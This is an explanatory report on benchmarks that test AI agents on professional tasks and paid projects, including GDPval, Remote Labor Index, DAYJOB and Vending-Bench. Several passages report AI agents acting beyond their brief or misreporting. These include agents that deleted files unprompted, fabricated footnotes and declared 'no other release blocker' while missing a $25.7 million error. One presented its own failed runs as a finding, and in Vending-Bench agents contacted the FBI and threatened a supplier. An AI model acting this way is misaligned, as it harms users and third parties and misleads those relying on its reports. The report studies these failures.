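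Developers also value task tests because a failure often points to something they can fix. The expert graders wrote down why they preferred one GDPval deliverable to another, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed the model to convert its documents into images and look at them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

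A diagnosis can be useful even when it is less certain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, although Astra did better on most other tests. Astra took far fewer turns (rounds of work with its tools), with 24 per task compared with 45 for Sol. It may have been stopping too early, and a developer could test this by making it continue.

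Task tests can also catch harmful behaviour that nobody was testing for. Vidgen and colleagues reviewed the records of all their test attempts and found 36 in which an agent had deleted files without being told to. That is about one attempt in 850, so a tester who ran only a few dozen would probably have missed it.

### Delegation or replacement

Brand and Burnham base their doubts about automating whole professions on three features of the tests. GDPval tasks are self-contained, so the AI never has to notice that something is missing. All the tests are one-shot, meaning the AI gets one request and returns one result, and cannot ask questions or respond to feedback. The tasks are also cut off from any real business's policies, strategy and confidential data.

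The people who build the tests largely agree. Patwardhan and colleagues list the first two features among GDPval's limitations and say they are working on more interactive tasks. Before designing APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who reported spending only 47% of their time on their profession's core activities. The benchmark's tasks come from these activities. Communication, meetings, administration and learning took up much of the respondents' remaining time.

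Brand and Burnham expect a shift towards delegation like the one in programming, where AI agents already write much of the code. They object that although an AI that does well on GDPval might also be good at asking questions and following company policy, its score can't show this.

Patwardhan and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much delegation would save. Suppose that a professional gives a task to an AI, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

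$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the AI's working time, $R$ is the time for the review, $w$ is the AI's win rate and $H$ is the time the professional would need alone. On the public tasks, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ averaged 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a professional, but with a win rate of 39% it reduced the total only to about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. The older GPT-4o won so rarely that using it would have cost more time than it saved.

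Better models raise $w$, but even if the AI won every time, the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable. The work would therefore go at most about three and a half times faster. The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the request, which the experiment with shorter requests suggests is worth counting. On the other hand, professionals may review faster with practice, and they may be able to correct a poor result without starting again. A firm whose staff worked three times as fast might well employ fewer people, even if AI hadn't taken over anyone's whole job.

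To save more than this, an employer would have to stop checking some of the work. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's and judged about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is less than 2% of all deliverables, but at one seven-hour task a day, it would still mean about one catastrophe every three months. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the rate of wins and ties doesn't show how many they make, because it counts a catastrophic report and a slightly weaker one both as losses.

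## What happens when the test is a complete paid project?

In October 2025, the best AI model matched or beat professionals in almost half of GDPval's comparisons, but the highest score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects was only 2.5%. By November 2026, the highest score had reached 41.3%. AI models improved a great deal in those 13 months, but testers also gave them more time, more money and better software, so the scores don't measure the models alone.

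### 240 projects from a freelance market

In one project in the index, the client supplies a photograph of an engagement ring and a table of specifications, and wants the same ring with a pointed oval stone instead of the rectangular one. The deliverable is a new 3D model, with realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Another project is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice recording.

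*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected the projects. They hired 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After filtering these samples and adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere, they had 240. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost thousands of dollars.

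The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 fields, including video, architecture, game development and audio. Judges have to be able to view the product in a web browser, so the selection favors work that people look at or listen to. The researchers left out work that requires a team, conversation with the client or a long wait for results. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving out content writing lowers the scores, while leaving out conversation with clients probably raises them, so a score of 40% does not mean that AI can do 40% of freelance work.

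Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as the commissioned work, and the majority verdict counts. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's deliverable is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics first but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards.

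The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high anyway because nearly everything failed. Two judges who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also ran more convincing checks. They re-examined every deliverable that the judges had accepted, and they found no wrong rejections in 50 randomly chosen comparisons. A sample of 50 can't rule out wrong rejections in up to about 6% of cases, though, so the true success rate in 2025 may have been a few points above 2.5%.

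### How the first agents failed

The judges wrote down the reasons for their evaluations, and Mazeika and colleagues sorted about 400 evaluations by the kind of fault. A deliverable could have several faults at once.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or produced childlike drawings made of simple geometric shapes. In one set of architectural pictures, the house looked different from one view to the next. Many of these faults would be obvious to anyone who opened the files. The researchers traced many failures to agents that could not check their own work, especially when that meant walking through a 3D building or playing a game.

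The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts, and they tended to be cheap projects. Manus, the top-scoring agent, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the money the professionals had earned. The shares of each type of fault are for agents from 2025 and have probably changed since, because newer agents deliver far more work that clients would accept.

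### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The conditions changed almost every time the record did.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Manus's own software, $30 budget per project |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Anthropic's Cowork software |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1%, later corrected to 15.8% | 24 hours, $150 per project, AI critic |
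| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | "High" effort, reported by Anthropic |

In 2025, agents that used the researchers' own scaffolds normally had one hour, even though half of the projects had taken a person more than 11 hours. Brand and Burnham add that these scaffolds included little of the software the projects required. Agents spent an average of $2.34 of the $30 available, so money was not the constraint. The researchers later extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75%, according to the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page.

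The changes in July 2026 were larger. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving each agent up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor if it needed one. The testers had noticed that agents overrated their own work, so they added a second agent as a critic. The critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out.

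The July record was first reported as 16.1%, for example in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. That figure covered only 218 projects. US export controls had interrupted the run, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety now reports 15.8%.

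Nobody knows exactly how much of the rise came from the new conditions, because the Center for AI Safety doesn't report running an older model under them. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same tools, time limit and kind of critic as Fable 5, and they scored 8.3% and 6.3%. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project while the others had $50, mainly because its developer charged more for the same amount of text. So the models probably did differ in ability, and better tools may help most when a model is good enough to use them.

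A rising automation rate does not by itself mean that AI has become the cheaper choice. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950, counting the failed attempts. The professionals charged an average of $633. Actual spending was lower because the testers chose a limit that most projects would not reach.

The 41.3% comes from a table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which refers readers to a separate document for the methods. The same table lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could move a score near 40% by about six points in either direction, so chance can't explain Fable 5.2's lead. Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by only one project. Models may also succeed less often on real work from other sources. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at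 real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

### Longer projects were not reliably harder

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the July 2026 results by how long they took people, agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The center concluded that a time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds at a given rate, is a poor summary of ability on this kind of work.

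The agents still could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a game in real time, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A project can also take a person many hours because it has a lot of detail, rather than because any one step is difficult. For example, a professional spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of their features. Brand and Burnham think such projects take so long mainly because they involve "a lot of fiddly details".

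The result fits the weak effect of length that Mertens and colleagues found in much smaller tasks. It is still rough, because the professionals reported their own hours and GPT-5.5 succeeded on only about 15 projects, too few to reveal a moderate decline. The Center for AI Safety also expects that the pattern may change as models improve.

### Why judging a project can be as hard as doing it

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both deliverables in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted it until its pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human judges' 3.3%. They then tried it on two models whose work it had not judged before.

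| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of about 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by about 2.3. With other reasonable adjustments, the factors were roughly 3 and 2.5. The judge still ranked the systems nearly correctly, so it could help a developer tell which of two models was better, but not how often a client would accept either one's work.

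For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file, move around in it and compare its shapes with the picture. An agent that can't use 3D software well enough to model the bathroom may not be able to use it well enough to do this check.

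This is why the Center for AI Safety regards judging as demanding work in its own right. Judging still takes people much less time than doing the project. In 2025, they needed an average of 11 minutes per verdict, partly because so many deliverables had obvious faults and a judge could stop at the first fatal one. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer, and judges to disagree more, as AI work improved. The reliability figures from 2025 are therefore a weak guide to how well people can judge a system that completes 41% of the projects.

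The AI critic may also have made faults harder for the automated judge to find. Agents in the July tests revised their work until another AI approved it, so the remaining faults were likely to be ones that AIs, including the judge, tend to miss. The Center for AI Safety did not test this explanation, but the same problem is likely whenever someone uses one AI to improve work and a similar one to grade it.

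The AI judge for APEX-Agents agreed with people far more often, but it only had to check short statements of fact. A judge of a ring design has to know that crude, rounded prongs like those on Fable 5's ring look unprofessional, even if the brief doesn't mention prongs.

### Letting code do the grading

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 1,500 tasks in 55 fields. Experts have already done each task as part of a real project. In one, an agent calculates legal fees from a register of bills. In another, it places and connects the components on a circuit board. A program, rather than a human or AI judge, then compares the result with a reference that the agent can't see.

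Grading by code gives the same result every time, and an attractive picture doesn't raise the score. However, someone first has to define the standard in terms a program can measure. This is easy for a total fee and very hard for the elegance of a ring, so the benchmark favours work with checkable results, much as the Remote Labor Index favours work that people can view in a browser.

The best agent passed 26% of the tasks when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, according to *Agents' Last Exam*, an introduction by Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, with 45.9% of 122 public tasks, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. Some of this rise probably comes from the choice of tasks. An earlier leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page used 147 public tasks.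 Between that set and the current one, Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 38.2% to 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 34.2% to 42.6%.

These are strict passes. The benchmark also gives a score with partial credit, which is 77.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. If each task it passed counts as 100%, the tasks it failed earned an average of about 58%. A client might finish such work quickly or have to start again, depending on which part is missing. The two scores are easy to confuse. OpenAI's launch page lists 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches the model's partial-credit score on the earlier leaderboard, when it fully completed only about a third of the tasks.

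Agents still fail almost all of the hardest tasks. In one manufacturing project, the agent has to build a 3D model of a plastic phone case from a flat drawing, simulate how the plastic will flow into a mould, and plan the path of the machine that cuts the part. Snorkel AI reported that no agent scored above 10% on such tasks and none passed a single one. In the launch version of *Agents' Last Exam*, the average pass rate in the hardest tier was 2.6% across the usual combinations of model and scaffold. In the October 2026 version, it is below 1%. The makers keep adding tasks, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that agents got worse.

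### When a project has many stages

In the Remote Labor Index, the agent receives each project all at once and hands in all its work at once. Large commissions seldom run that way. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 11 projects, with 150 subtasks in total, rebuilt from real materials with the help of 13 experts. The projects include a company refinancing, a fraud investigation and a home design, and the originals lasted weeks or months. New documents and feedback from simulated clients arrive between 2 and 15 times per project, and the agent has to build each part on the files it made earlier, including any mistakes in them.

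In the refinancing, the agent's findings about the company shape the proposed loan terms, which go into a financial model for the lenders. Suppose the client corrects the amount of a payment. The agent can easily record the correction in a list of changes, but it also has to put the new amount into the schedule that the model uses, and then find every later figure and conclusion that depended on the old amount.

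Liu and colleagues graded each subtask when the agent submitted it, and graded the complete set of files at the end. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of seven systems on the final delivery, with 65.0 points out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. Opus 5 reached the pass mark of 90 points on half of the subtasks, while no other system passed more than 36%. Both developers had released newer models when the results came out in November 2026, so current systems may do better.

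All seven systems scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final delivery than on the subtasks. In one case, a closing memo and a task register named different obstacles as the one holding up the project. In another, a register still listed a design decision as valid after a later decision had replaced it. Each document could look reasonable to someone who hadn't read the others.

The gap does not directly measure how much damage early mistakes did. The final rubric also grades whether the files agree with each other and whether the whole package is complete. These are harder to achieve than a good single document, so an agent could lose points even if it made no more mistakes than before. Grading them is still reasonable from a client's point of view, because lenders who receive two different payment schedules don't know which one to use, even if most of the other files are excellent.

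### What the client has already done

Mazeika and colleagues argue that performance on project tests can be evidence of broader ability. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having merely been fitted to the test, would probably have many of the general abilities people use to learn new jobs. They also acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score on their index might still do worse than people at work the index doesn't cover.

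Much of that work takes place before a project begins. The professionals in the Remote Labor Index wrote their briefs after finishing the projects, so they knew what information was required, and the researchers went back to them when something was missing. The agents' instructions include "Do not ask any questions." DeliverBench lets clients answer and object, but the testers decide when, and they have divided each project into subtasks with written instructions.

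Before an agent receives the tree-care project, somebody has decided that the company should advertise, chosen an animation over a leaflet, and recorded the voice-over. A person in charge of the company's marketing would have to do all this first, and would also have to find out months later whether the advertisement had brought in any customers.

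## Can AI work out what needs doing when nobody spells it out?

People who give an AI a task or project usually describe the problem first. Testers can leave out part of that description to see whether the AI works it out from the files, as a new employee might have to. In autumn 2026, the best AI system fully met the standard in about a quarter of its attempts at such tasks in healthcare and finance. On tasks from one research organisation's office, even the leading systems produced nothing that the staff would have accepted without changes.

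### Short requests and crowded folders

DAYJOB, the benchmark that contains the fund reports with the mispriced South African share, has 130 tasks, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance. A professional would need an estimated 13.6 hours on average for a healthcare task and 16.6 for a finance task, but the requests are short. Finley and colleagues report that healthcare requests average 49 words, compared with 337 for GDPval's public tasks, and that even the shortest GDPval request is longer than 94% of the healthcare ones. Healthcare tasks come with about 20 files on average and finance tasks with about 26, compared with about one for GDPval tasks.

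The shortest request is one sentence asking for "a brief document" about a case for "the upcoming M&M". An M&M, or morbidity and mortality conference, is a meeting where clinicians review a case that went badly. The agent has to work out what the document should contain and which of the patient's records matter. Many files in these folders are irrelevant. One nursing patient's chart, for example, includes records of fire drills. Other files contradict each other. In one finance task, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but in a screenshot of a later chat message, the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%.

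Every task also includes a standard instruction to infer the role, the workplace and the deliverables from the files, and not to ask for clarification. DAYJOB therefore tests whether an agent can find out what is wanted by reading, but not whether it would ask the right colleague, which is often quicker in an office.

The rubrics have a median of 47.5 criteria in healthcare and 57.5 in finance. Some criteria give credit for actions that the request never mentions, such as sending a patient to a hospital that can treat strokes. Others prohibit a plausible mistake. These prohibitions make up 16% of the criteria in healthcare and 8% in finance, and they prevent an agent from succeeding by flagging everything as a problem. In the fund task, an agent that called every odd-looking price an error would fail on the share that had been through a stock split.

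### Scores on DAYJOB

Finley and colleagues tested 30 configurations, each combining a model with a setting for how much it reasons. The official score counts only strict passes, but the paper also reports how many attempts would pass if meeting 90% of the criteria were enough.

| | Healthcare, all criteria | Healthcare, 90% of criteria | Finance, all criteria | Finance, 90% of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
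| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.7% | 62.4% | 23.9% | 58.3% |
| Median configuration | 0.6% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 10.4% |

Opus 5.5 came first in both fields. GPT-6 Astra was far behind in healthcare, with strict passes on 11.6% of attempts, but close in finance, at 21.5%. Ten of the 30 configurations never passed a healthcare task, and 19 scored below 5% in both fields.

These scores are lower than those on GDPval, but the short requests may not be the main reason. DAYJOB's tasks are also about twice as long, the folders are fuller and the grading is stricter. To separate these causes, a tester would have to give agents the same DAYJOB tasks with detailed requests. Patwardhan and colleagues did the reverse with GDPval, shortening its detailed requests. Finley and colleagues don't report such an experiment, or how often professionals would pass. An experienced accountant might well miss one criterion out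 of 57, and would normally have web access, which the agents lacked.

The grader was an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. It opened the delivered files, recalculated figures where necessary and gave evidence for each verdict. AI graders may favour work by related models, and the paper includes no comparison with human graders, so Opus 5.5's lead deserves some caution. But favouritism can't fully explain the ranking, because Claude Fable 5.1 ranked below GPT-6 Astra in both fields.

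Surge AI, which made DAYJOB, sells training data and the services of human experts to AI developers, so it benefits commercially if a benchmark shows that models still lack professional skills. Outsiders can check much of the work, because the company has published all the healthcare tasks, 50 of the finance tasks and the software that runs the test.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $7 in healthcare and $11 in finance, far less than two days of a professional's pay. But an employer doesn't know in advance which quarter of the attempts will be complete, so someone has to check them all. The only way to discover that a report is missing something may be to read the same 20 files.

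### Two small errors found and a large one missed

The fund task shows how an agent can do careful work and still miss the main problem. The share in question, Nerovexa, is one of ten whose prices an employee typed into the system by hand from pictures of a price screen attached to an email. The screen gives the currency as ZAr, which means cents, but a table typed in the same email gives it as ZAR, which means rand. An agent that compares the fund reports only with the table will find that they agree. To catch the error, it has to look at the picture, notice the lower-case "r" and know that it means cents.

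The reports also contain two smaller errors. The firm has rules about which supplier's price to use for each kind of holding, and in two cases somebody had used the wrong supplier's price. Together, these errors understated the fund's value by $132,000. GPT-5.6 Sol found both and recommended withholding the reports. But it did not question the price of Nerovexa, and it wrote in its final message, "No other release blocker was identified."

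The error the agent missed overstated the fund by $25.7 million, nearly 200 times the net effect of the two errors it found. The agent correctly advised holding the reports, so a grader who checked only for a yes or no would have given it full marks. But it also said there were no other errors, so the colleague who asked would have corrected the two small ones and sent the client a report with the largest error still in it.

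### What a looser standard lets through

Failing an attempt for one missed criterion out of 57 can seem harsh. About one in ten of Opus 5.5's attempts did fail by exactly one criterion. Near misses like these explain only part of the low scores, however, as a rough calculation shows. If an agent meets each of $K$ criteria independently with probability $p$, its strict pass rate is

$$P = p^{K}$$

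With 50 criteria, a pass rate of 24% corresponds to $p \approx 0.97$. An agent that met each criterion independently with that probability would miss more than five in fewer than 1% of its attempts. Opus 5.5 missed more than a tenth of the criteria in about 40% of its attempts, so its misses must come in clusters. Some tasks are harder than others. Criteria also depend on one another. An agent that overlooks the price in cents misses at least three, because it also can't state the size of the overstatement or advise waiting until somebody corrects it.

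Lowering the pass mark to 90% raises Opus 5.5's score to about 60%, but it also lets some serious failures through, because every criterion counts equally. In Finley and colleagues' example from the fund task, a memo might report the $25.7 million overstatement but say the reports can go out once somebody confirms that the price was in cents. Confirming this doesn't correct the figure in the reports, so the client would still receive the wrong one. The memo would fail only one of the 20 criteria, so it would pass if the pass mark were 95%.

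An agent that overlooked the cents would miss at least three of the 20 criteria, so it would fail even with a pass mark of 90%. In a rubric with 60 criteria, the same three misses would leave it with 95%, enough to pass. A score of 60% at the looser standard may be a fair estimate of how often Opus 5.5 produces a useful draft, but it doesn't measure how often the draft contains the most important fact.

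### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An agent can also notice a problem and do nothing about it. In one healthcare task, a clinician asks the agent to interpret some blood tests before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary weakness of the face. The clinician plans to treat it with the steroid prednisone. The patient's chart mentions neck pain after moving heavy furniture and slightly slurred speech. It doesn't record whether the patient could move the forehead or close the eyelids, which would help distinguish Bell's palsy from a stroke.

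These details suggest the patient may have a torn artery in the neck. The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis, withhold the prednisone until someone rules out a tear or a stroke, and recommend an urgent transfer. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that facial weakness with neck pain could have a vascular cause, but then wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and found it reasonable to start the drug and discharge the patient. A Grok model given the same chart recommended keeping the patient for emergency evaluation.

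GPT-5.6 Sol had the medical knowledge it needed, but it mistakenly took the clinician's diagnosis as settled because the request was only about the blood tests. A developer might reduce such mistakes by training or instructing models to challenge what they are told, although an agent that challenges every diagnosis would waste a clinician's time.

In other failed attempts, the agents never noticed the problem. In one task, the agent must write a summary to accompany a patient to surgery to remove dead tissue from an amputation wound. Grok 4.6 gathered the relevant facts, including a growing ulcer that two courses of antibiotics had not helped, but recommended aggressive surgery. The facts fit pyoderma gangrenosum, a skin disease that surgery can make worse, and under the rubric, the agent should advise waiting for a biopsy or a specialist.

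Finance agents made similar mistakes with numbers. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Max had to work out whether a company should print its own cheques or pay another firm to do it. It counted electronic payments, such as payroll and taxes, as printed cheques, so it used a figure of 2,838 cheques for 2025 when the company had printed 138. It recommended paying the other firm, which costs more at the true number. In another task, Grok 4.6 advised a furniture retailer to borrow money for a new shop. In the forecasts it relied on, customers' returns were added to sales in five existing shops instead of subtracted. With returns subtracted, the loan would break the limit the company had agreed with its lender.

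A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would probably miss such errors, because the agents calculated consistently from wrong inputs. To catch them, the reviewer would have to ask whether 2,838 is a believable number of cheques for this company, and nothing in the request prompts the agent or the reviewer to ask that.

### Problems the client doesn't know to raise

In the hardest kind of unstated work, a client asks a clear question but should have asked a different one. The tax edition of DAYJOB, which the makers of Finley and colleagues' benchmark released in October 2026, includes an example. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

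US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both of Anna's dates satisfy this rule, but the five-year window moves with the date of sale. For a sale at the end of August 2027, the window starts in August 2022 and includes exactly two years in which she lived there. After that, it includes less than two, and she could lose the whole exclusion. Sales often fall through or take longer than planned, so an adviser should mention the deadline even though neither of her dates is close to it.

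GPT-6 Astra answered Anna's question correctly in all five attempts but never mentioned the deadline. Opus 5.5 mentioned it in all five, so the difference on this task is unlikely to be luck. But this is a single task that the company chose as an illustration, so it can't show that Opus 5.5 generally takes more initiative. Opus 5.5 also made mistakes in what it volunteered. When a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts, it told them they weren't legally married and based its advice on that unverified assumption.

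The tax edition has 50 tasks with a total of 1,789 files. In one task, the client believes that his silo-servicing company operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' movements shows them working in five states, each of which may tax the company. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score, passing 10.8% of attempts, followed by Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the criteria. Opus 5.5 passed about 24% in healthcare and finance, where the standard was stricter, so the tax tasks seem considerably harder for it. The scores cover calculation, evidence and finished tax forms as well as initiative, and they don't show which of these caused most of the failures.

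### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Employers can test whether AI can handle their vague requests by trying it on work their staff have already done. Anson Ho did this for Epoch AI in February 2026 with three tasks, chosen to be important to the job and fairly difficult for AI. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task trying to get an AI agent to produce something good enough to use, but all three attempts failed.

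One task was to rebuild a website that lets visitors experiment with GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation might affect economic growth. The model has over 40 parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, received the GATE paper, the original site's address and a description of the graphs. It built a site that worked and looked good, but many of the site's predictions were far from the original's, and visitors couldn't compare different settings. The agent could have found the wrong predictions by comparing the two sites.

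Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, and supplied the data and some earlier articles as a guide to style. The draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions and gave explanations without evidence. Ho gave about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and the article still had so many small faults that Ho would rather have started over.

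The remaining task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes a person about two hours and requires almost no judgement. Claude struggled to copy the text at all. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text into Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

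Only some of these failures involved unstated work. Writing the article required a sense of what Epoch AI's readers expect, which Ho could only partly convey through examples and comments. Moving the finished article didn't require this, and the agents failed at it because they used the software badly. Ho expected progress on all three tasks but put the chances of success by the end of 2026 at only 5% to 10%. Ho gave even chances of success by late 2027 or early 2028 for the website, by mid-2028 for moving an article, and by late 2028 or early 2029 for writing one.

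### Eleven tasks judged by the standards for staff

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October 2026 and called the result the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each of six models received its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

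Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that a score of 100% would mean the organisation could hand the task over to AI. If an employee had submitted the deliverables behind that 65% average, they would have rejected every one or sent it back for revision. They also warn that 65% of the criteria may represent much less than 65% of the difficulty, since the models could be meeting mostly the easy ones.

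The leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required them to judge what mattered. One task was to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who saw so many empty answers should suspect the experiment first.

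In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from. It produced a chart so crowded with information that readers would have struggled to find the point, while a human designer given the same task made a simple one. The examples contained no rule about how much to leave out, so Fable 5.1 would have had to infer one.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI has now partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to show what AI still can't do. But if staff keep removing the tasks that AI masters, the scores on the remaining ones will understate how much of the office's work AI has taken over. The sample is also small and comes from a single organisation whose staff study AI.

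Two of the six models in Hong's November test, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had described Fable 5.2's 174 points as a new record. Yet none of the six models met the standard for an employee. Because that standard is all or nothing, a model could improve a lot and still fall short of it. Staff would still notice the improvement, because they would have fewer mistakes to correct before using the work.

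## What happens when an AI runs a business or holds a role for weeks?

A test comes closest to a whole job when an AI gets a position and a goal and has to decide for itself what to do each day. Since 2025, testers have put AI agents in charge of simulated vending machines, real vending machines, a shop and a café. In the simulation, the best agents now turn $500 into about $16,000 in a year. The real businesses have had much more mixed results, and it is harder to tell why.

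### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether an agent could keep doing simple work properly for a long time. Backlund and Petersson, the two founders of Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, gave the agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots. It had to find wholesalers through a search engine, order goods by email and set prices. To restock the machine, it instructed a second AI, which stood in for a person on site. The fee for the machine was $2 a day, and a run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

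An AI model wrote the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers. The customers came from a formula, which was roughly

$$\text{sales} = B \times f(p) \times d \times m \times w \times v + \text{noise}$$

Here $B$ is a product's normal daily sales, and $f(p)$ falls as its price $p$ rises above a reference price. The factors $d$, $m$ and $w$ adjust for the day of the week, the month and the weather, and $v$ raises sales when there is a good variety of products. The agent could not see the formula but could discover parts of it from its sales figures. In the most successful run, it worked out that it sold more at weekends.

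The score was the agent's net worth, its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218. One person, who played for five hours without preparation, reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and only one of its five runs finished with more than the $500 in cash it started with. In the run with the highest net worth, it kept buying new products when it could have restocked from its own storeroom.

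### How a late delivery became a crisis

The failed runs usually began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, although they could come later that day. The agent then tried to restock the machine and failed. A person could have checked the storeroom again in the afternoon.

In one run, Sonnet instead concluded that the business had collapsed and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had looked in the storeroom only once, accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily threats with deadlines that shrank to one second. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then worked out from the date on an old email that the goods had come and started selling again.

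The agents could order and restock, but they failed to recover from their own small mistakes. Separate tests of ordering and restocking would probably have missed this weakness. The agents also did less as time went on, and on average every model stopped selling before its runs ended.

A full memory may be one reason the agents stopped selling, but it can't be the only one. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, roughly 20,000 words, plus any notes they chose to look up. Most models kept selling for some time after this memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

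### From $500 to $16,000

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the simulation harsher. Suppliers may now cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Every run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and is scored only on the final bank balance. The best agents are good at getting low prices and keep working at the same rate all year, avoiding the decline that ended many early runs.

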